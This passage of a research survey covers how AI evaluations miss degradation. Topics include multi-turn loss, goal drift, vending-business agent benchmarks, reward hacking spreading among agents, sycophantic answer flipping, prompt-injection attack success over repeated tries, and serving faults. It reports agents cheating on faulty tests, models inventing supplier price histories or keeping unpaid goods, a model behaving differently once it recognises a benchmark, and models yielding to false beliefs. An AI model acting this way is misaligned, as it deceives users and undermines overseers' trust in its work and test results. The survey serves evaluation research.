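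In another condition, after a split conversation had gone wrong, the user restated every fact in a final message and asked the model to try again. GPT-4o scored 76.6 over four of the tasks, compared with 90.9 when the restated facts were the only message. The model had the same information both times, so the difference comes from the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it. This resembles the self-conditioning on errors seen in long tasks.

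The researchers divide the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. If $S$ is the set of scores from ten runs of one task,

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude $A$ is roughly the model's best-case score, and unreliability $U$ is the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting the task lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%.

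Part of this contrast comes from the formulas, because four of the six types of task are pass/fail. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that passes in nine of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 10. If it passes in anywhere from two to eight runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. So "aptitude hardly fell" means that the models could still solve most of the tasks at least occasionally. This supports the researchers' advice to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message, but the average score is a better measure of how often a user will get a correct answer.

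Even with the temperature lowered to zero, GPT-4o's unreliability in split conversations was still about 30 points. In the 2026 conference version, Laban and colleagues add that warning models about incomplete instructions improved scores by only about 1%. They also point out that the scoring favours split conversations, since a model can answer after every message and gets credit for its best attempt.

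Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, performance dropped by 33% on average, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training can also reduce the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec's *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained small open models to respond to a task split across messages as they would to the full instruction. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

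These results fit the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that models misjudge what the user wants rather than lose the ability to do the task. An early guess can be reasonable, since a user who gives half the requirements may want a rough draft, but the model is at fault if it doesn't revise that draft once the user gives the rest.

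### Goals under pressure

Agents on long jobs also receive messages that pull them away from their goal. In a simulation by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, an agent managed a share portfolio with a goal such as maximising profit. It then received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal, lowering carbon emissions. None of them told it to change its goal. With $\phi_b$ as the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, and $\phi_e$ as the share under pressure, the drift score is

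$$GD = \max(\phi_b - \phi_e,\; 0)$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% gets a drift score of 0.2. The score is calculated for each pair of runs and then averaged. Improvements count as 0, so some noise is counted as drift. If one pair falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1, the average is 0.05 instead of 0.

When the instructions only stated a profit goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. The high scores are therefore hard to interpret as faults. Some of the emails came from people with a stake in the fund, and a human manager might reasonably listen to them.

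In a harder test, the agent pursued profit for a while and then had to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds, or over 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Agents were more likely to keep old shares that they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues used two controls to find the cause of the drift. In one, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift was much lower. In the other, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of replaced replies. Distance from the instructions therefore seems to matter less than the pattern of the agent's past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

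In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted noticeably in 30 rounds. But several of the other models drifted when they took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted. GPT-5.1 was the only one that resisted consistently across the share-trading experiments. In some runs, the model taking over recognised the right goal and bought the right shares, but didn't sell the wrong ones it had inherited.

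Unclear instructions caused part of this drift. GPT-5-mini drifted under the original wording but did not drift when the instructions stated that the budget included shares the fund already held.

The researchers also tested whether agents change when they should. After an agent had spent 15 rounds maximising profit, they rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently carried on maximising profit, although the same Claude model had shown no drift in the pressure test. A model can therefore get a low drift score simply because it keeps doing what it was already doing.

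Whether drift is bad also depends on the goal. In a second simulation, the agent's goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency department, while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Treating the sickest first counted as drift. Newer models mostly recovered from inherited drift in this setting, so results from the share-trading test may not carry over to other jobs. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

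### A year of running a business

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, extended these tests to much longer runs, in which an agent ran a simulated vending machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Each job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was easy, but performance often got worse over time. Some agents misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. These breakdowns did not cluster around the point when the context window filled up.

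The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives the agent $500 and a simulated year. The simulation includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017 and GPT-5.2 made $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. GPT-6 Astra has since reached $15,515, with a margin of error of $1,074, according to the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, the company that runs the test. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

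These balances show that agents can now keep a business going for a simulated year, but they don't measure drift. A low balance can come from weak bargaining in the first week or from confusion in the eleventh month. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with many vending sites, was built partly because it is hard to tell from final outcomes why agents fail. To measure drift directly, a benchmark could give the agent the same ordering decision, with the same stock and prices, early and late in the year and compare its choices.

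The balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second overall with $14,428, but kept goods it had not paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers. It made $9,235, about $1,900 less than the older Opus 5, a difference smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's result.

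Some models also recognise the benchmark they are being tested on. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap. It placed only small orders, missed the bulk discounts and came twelfth. Its caution may be a response to the test rather than a sign of how it would run a real shop.

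Andon Labs has since moved to real money with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent and run online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money in the first 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little. Three days is too short to reveal much about drift, and ranking by profit favours an agent that does almost nothing.

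### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in teams also read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written to fool the test, but agents could report the fault or submit honest code that failed. Working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

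A single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Testing each model on its own would have missed most of this cheating.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed only the information about it in the record, which separates the effect of permission from that of imitation. Permission clearly matters, since a single sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. An agent might take such a sentence, or an accepted cheat, as evidence that the rule no longer applies. But when the record included an audit that reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats,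 and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Those agents had no reason to think the rule had changed, so the evidence they saw didn't justify cheating. They may have copied the cheat because it showed them how to pass.

The effect depended largely on what remained in the agent's context. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

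Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat was marked as accepted in the record. After a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was labeled as accepted. Repeating the warning helped. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

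## Stability under pushback and repeated attack

Factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA Verified ask each question once and don't challenge the answer. When challenged, models often abandon correct answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions and responded to each correct answer with one argument for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed such differences. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.3 70B answered about the same share of questions correctly, 81% and 80%, but Qwen abandoned 39% of its correct answers and Llama abandoned 76%.

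Models seem especially likely to abandon correct answers that depend on remembered facts. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that four other models agreed on a wrong answer. On average, the models gave up 23% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 71% on the original SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. Without a search tool, a model can't check a disputed birth date the way it can redo a disputed calculation.

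### The pushback test

To test this over several turns, researchers keep the questions that a model answers correctly, object to each answer repeatedly, and grade the reply each time. If $t^*$ is the turn at which the model first abandons its answer, the flip rate by turn $T$ is

$$F(T) = \Pr(t^* \le T \mid \text{first answer correct})$$

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged nine reasoning models' answers with eight objections in random order, including "Are you sure?" and a claim that most people disagree. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, answering 94.9% of 700 questions correctly, but it kept only 48% of those correct answers through all eight objections. GPT-5.1 initially answered 82.6% correctly and kept 94% of those answers. Claude 4.5 was therefore right throughout on 45% of all the questions, and GPT-5.1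 on 78%.

GPT-5.1's accuracy was 82.6% initially and averaged 98.9% during the objections. The two percentages cover different sets of questions, because Li and colleagues challenged only answers that were right to begin with. They nevertheless suggest that such rises show models using the extra turns to correct errors.

Many flips are temporary. In half of Claude's conversations with a flip, it was wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right answer. To reflect when errors happen, Li and colleagues use a position-weighted score,

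$$\text{PWC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i\gamma^i, \qquad 0<\gamma<\tfrac12$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer in round $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma$ below one half, each round counts for more than all later rounds combined. A model that wavers at the first objection and then holds firm scores lower than one that resists once and stays wrong from then on, although most users would prefer the first. The flip rate and the accuracy of the final answer are easier to interpret.

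*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) put models under pressure for up to 25 turns. A language model played a user who was sure of a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and tailored each message to the last reply. A run counted as a collapse only if the tested model asserted the false belief as its own view. The study also included 100 conversations in which the user took a stereotype for granted.

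| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | False belief, by turn 25 | Mean collapse turn, false belief | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 14.7 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 11.0 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 7.8 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 6.0 | 62% |

A five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses, which came at around turn 9 on average. The mean collapse turn across all runs is 14.7, but this is less informative because the 35 runs without a collapse are counted as turn 25.

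The false-belief rates include two to eight questions per model that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and graded the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 turns.

A model can collapse while still keeping track of the correct fact. In 83% of DeepSeek's collapses on false beliefs, the correct fact was still in its written reasoning. It gave in about the traffic lights at turn 12, after writing in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie.

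More turns don't always make models yield more. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about images, and spreading the pressure over several turns reduced yielding on every dataset except PathVQA.

### How the user objects

Flip rates depend heavily on what the simulated user says. DeepSeek collapsed on 20% of Tang and colleagues' false-belief questions by turn 5 when the four follow-up messages were written in advance, and on 50% when the simulated user adapted its messages. Models weakened their positions more often after emotional appeals than after other tactics, but the simulated user chose when to make those appeals, so they may not have caused the difference.

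Suggesting an answer in the objection also has a large effect. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that it made small open models agree with the user 14 to 50 points more often. They were checking a finding from an older benchmark, SycEval, that objections do more harm before the model answers than afterwards. But SycEval's milder objections named an answer only when they came before the model's own. When the objections named an answer in both positions, the result reversed in three of five comparisons. They also cite an early test that used only "are you sure?" and changed 46% of answers across ten models.

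Which models hold their answers best can depend on how the user objects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 models on moral questions. When the user stated the opposite view with some confidence, the rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its answer rose by 38 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 13. When the user only expressed doubt, GPT-5-mini's rate rose by 5 points and Haiku's by 22. Across ten of the models, rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated.

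These increases are measured against a control in which the researchers deleted the objection and asked the model to answer again:

$$\Delta = F_{\text{objection}} - F_{\text{no objection}}$$

On longer arithmetic problems, Haiku changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection. The choice of questions also affects the result. Stating an opposing view raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 25 points over all the moral questions, but by 92 points on the ten where its repeated answers had been most divided.

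### Answers that ought to change

Like tests of goal drift, pushback tests also need cases where the model ought to change, which here means wrong answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used the same objections on right and wrong answers. The two models abandoned about 42% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $f$ the share of right answers lost and $r$ the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy after the objection is

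$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)r$$

With $f = 0.42$ and $r = 0.13$, a model that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 49%. Some imbalance is expected, because a model that drops a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

An objection alone supplies almost no evidence, so in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) objected only to right answers and supplied a reference note after wrong ones. They then trained small open models to resist the objections. On a fact-checking test, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up fell by 33 points, which would look like a success if the flip rate were the only measure. But the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after reading the note also fell, by 54 points.

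Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off when the pressure came from other models. Telling models to reflect raised the share of right MMLU answers they kept by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of true corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. Having models work through the question first improved both, but only in subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. It did not improve both on SimpleQA.

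Huang and Zhang found that two models with high flip rates can behave very differently on arithmetic questions. When a user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, largely because it redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16 points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any new work. These results are a good reason to report the direction of flips whenever a question has a correct answer.

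Graders also have to distinguish sympathy from agreement. In one example from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a manager insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should acknowledge the manager's frustration but keep saying there is no proof of intent. If the manager then shows it a verified message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate, the model should change its view. Across 500 scenarios, the eight models tested tended to yield to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive.

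### One try and many tries

An attacker can also try repeatedly, and may need to succeed only once. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them. The Princeton study of agent reliability did not test agents against attacks like these.

Pass@k is the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ tries. If tries are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, pass@100 is about 63%.

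But suppose that one test scenario in 100 always fails and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is again 1% on the first try, and it is still 1% after 100. If $q_i$ is the attacker's chance per try in scenario $i$, the average over $N$ scenarios is

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right]$$

$A(k)$ distinguishes the two systems but doesn't show which scenarios fail, so testers need to publish a curve for each scenario. A company could then make the second system safe by removing the agent's access in the one bad scenario, while the first system needs better protection in every scenario.

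*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get models to break their rules. On each item, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average of this chance over all items falls much more slowly, because repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy items and leave those where each attempt has almost no chance.

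### What developers report

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results. The table combines figures from its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures are as reported by VentureBeat and by two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm.

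| Model and test | Number of tries | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

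If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, Opus 4.5's 4.7% attack success rate on a single try would have grown to 38% after 10 tries and 99% after 100. The actual rate after 100 was 63%, so some scenarios were much harder to break than others. For Opus 4.6, the type of task mattered more than the safeguards.

Attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of scenarios, but its resistance to more tries is uncertain. If tries are independent, the rate after 100 could be anywhere from 2%, if a few scenarios account for all the failures, to about 13%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. In a separate browser test, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, so we can be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

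Other developers reveal less. According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no injection tests for Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks made directly through chat but higher ones against attacks through tools and outside content.

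### Fixed and adaptive tests

Testing against a fixed set of attacks measures their average success rate, but a real attacker looks for whichever attack works. A defence that stops 99 of 100 known attacks has a failure rate of 1%, yet someone who finds the remaining attack can use it every time. Developers can also tune their defences to a published set of attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), one defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% when the attacks were adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported failure rates of at most 50% under adaptive attack for several defences, including this one. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on the attacker as well as the defence, and a stronger attacker may succeed more often. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1, human testers succeeded in 13%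 of scenarios and an automated attacker in 84%.

Fixed tests can also make a useless defence look good. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so almost any defence would have had a near-perfect score. Most defences that stopped the fixed attacks did much worse when the benchmark generated new attacks.

Even a failed adaptive attack is only weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an automated attacker, but does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness because the attacker got no feedback it could use to improve. Willison (2026), a software developer, warns that 6,000 failed attempts on one assistant don't rule out success by a more skilled attacker.

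Attackers and tests both change, so results should be reported with a date and a description of the attacker. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5's result on a Gray Swan benchmark as the best yet, and the following month Opus 5 took the lead on Gray Swan's injection test. Anthropic's June card for Sonnet 5 relied partly on a new injection benchmark, so its figures may not be comparable with those in earlier cards.

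## Changes in the service behind a fixed model name

A hosted model's behavior can change while its name stays the same, because the developer controls everything behind the endpoint. A dated snapshot name fixes only the weights, so the developer can still change the rest of the service.

| Part of the service | What can change under the same name |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer retrains the model and puts the new version behind an undated name |
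| Numerical precision | Chips round the raw scores differently, which can swap two nearly equal tokens |
| Routing | Requests go to servers with other hardware or settings |
| Sampling code | The software draws tokens from the probabilities in a different way |
| System prompt | The developer edits the hidden instructions that come before each conversation |
| Default reasoning effort | The model reasons for a shorter or longer time before it replies |
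| Memory handling | The scaffold drops or summarises different parts of the history |

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of such changes, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. One task asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4% according to some accounts, and from 84% to 51% according to others.

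Both pairs of figures are correct. In the first version of the paper, all 500 test numbers were prime. A later version added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers.

| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | All 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version called almost every number composite, so it failed on a test made up only of primes. (Press reports added to the confusion. Fortune (2023) wrote that GPT-4 had recognised 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked, but the figure covers 500 different numbers.)

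Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that people were mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from months of expensive pre-training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it changes how the model responds. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers with no divisor under 30, which rules out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version called nearly all of them prime. In its written reasoning, it listed the possible divisors but didn't divide by them.

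The March version's 84% on the mixed set does not refute this criticism, even though guessing would score only 50%. About 67% of the composites in the paper's range end in an even digit or a 5, so a rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. GPT-4 may not have used that rule, but its score is no evidence that it could do anything harder.

Part of the change was that the June version no longer followed the instruction to think step by step. Its replies to the prime-number questions averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 for the March version. The March version scored only 59.6% without that instruction.

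The programming results separate behaviour from ability more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed when submitted exactly as written fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. The June version was better at programming, but most of its replies would have failed in any company's software that ran them unedited.

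For opinion questions, the study also measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version, which any measurement of drift needs. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June), so most of the 27% came from the change of version. Some changes were improvements. For example, a well-known trick for getting models to break their rules worked on 78% of harmful requests to GPT-4 in March and 31% in June.

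None of this shows whether ChatGPT had become worse overall, as many users believed. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but he also criticised OpenAI for not publishing release notes. Snapshots protected developers from changes only temporarily, because OpenAI kept each one available for just a few months.

### Three serving faults in 2025

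A service can also get worse when the model's weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to Anthropic's coding agent go to the wrong servers. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18%.

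On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The fault sometimes caused the servers to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in the sampling code. Before drawing a token, the servers narrow the choice to the most likely ones. Parts of this calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely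 tokens. With some batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong tokens. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final result still records a pass. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

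Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

### Three product changes in 2026

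According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), three changes made Claude Code and two related products worse in March and April. The API was not affected, so a benchmark run through it would not have detected the decline.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Avoid long waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
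| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make it cheaper to resume a session | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| System prompt limits the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Make Opus 4.7 less wordy | Coding quality fell |

Each change got past Anthropic's testing for a different reason. The company's evaluations detected that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but the company decided the shorter waits were worth it. It told users about the change and made the setting easier to see, but most stayed on the default. The average test result gave little indication of how much the change would bother users doing hard work.

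The change to idle sessions contained a bug. The software should have deleted the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was working, the agent could lose the reasoning behind its current task. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic later tested its automated reviewer on the faulty code, along with the related code needed for context. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

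The new system prompt included an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. The prompt passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

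Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable will reach users gradually, after a trial period. More of its staff will use the same version as the public. LeadDev quotes a software executive who welcomed the report but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. Some users wanted notice of changes as well as tests. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who called it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one.

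### One user's session files

By then, users had their own evidence. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reported an analysis of 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 Claude Code session files from four programming projects. Claude did the analysis and wrote the report. The main measure was the number of files the agent read per edit.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
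|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These measures have an advantage over a pass rate because they describe how the agent works and every session provides data for them. An agent that edits files it hasn't read is also more likely to break something, even if the tests still pass.

The analysis is good evidence that this user's sessions changed, but much weaker evidence of why. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, on more projects, so the work changed along with the results. Most of the January logs were lost, and the first period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last. The weekly ratio had also already fallen from 21.8 to 5.2 by the week of 9 February, during the supposedly good period.

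The report's most striking number is its least informative, because it comes from a script that the user wrote in response to the agent quitting early. The script, triggered by phrases such as "should I continue?", kept the agent working. It fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before, but it had little or no chance to fire earlier.

The timing also doesn't fit Anthropic's account very well. Reads per edit dropped sharply in mid-February, before 4 March, the date of the first change Anthropic identified. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the logs may cover two models, which could explain the drop. According to the report's own estimate, reasoning was already 67% shorter by late February and hardly changed when Anthropic began hiding the reasoning text in March. This doesn't support the user's suspicion that Anthropic cut the amount of reasoning at that point.

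Another possible cause is a setting called adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each turn how much to reason. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, looked at five sessions that another user had sent in. All five had requested high effort, but the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts. To tell these causes apart, the user would have needed a fixed set of saved tasks, such as twenty, to rerun every week from the same starting files.

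### How many items a comparison needs

Noise is a large part of why developers miss such faults. Suppose a model's true success rate falls from 70% to 67%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed. If the tester uses different items in each period and runs each one once, it becomes

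$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,(v_1+v_2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the fall, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of a single pass/fail result in the two periods, each about $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. The tester needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.42}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}700$$

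items in each period.

Detecting a rare fault takes far more items, because the number required is inversely proportional to $\delta^2$. In early August, the routing error affected 0.8% of requests. If it ruined all of them, a 70% success rate would fall to 69.44%, and detecting that fall of 0.56 points would take about 105,000 items per period. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests. On the same assumption, the success rate would have fallen by 11 points, and a test run during that hour would have needed fewer than 300 items to detect it.

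Public trackers use much smaller samples. MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in its daily score is statistically significant only if it is at least about 13.8 points, compared with 4.8 points for 350 tasks and 2.3 for 1,400. The daily test would still miss a true fall of exactly 13.8 points about half the time, because chance would make the measured fall smaller.

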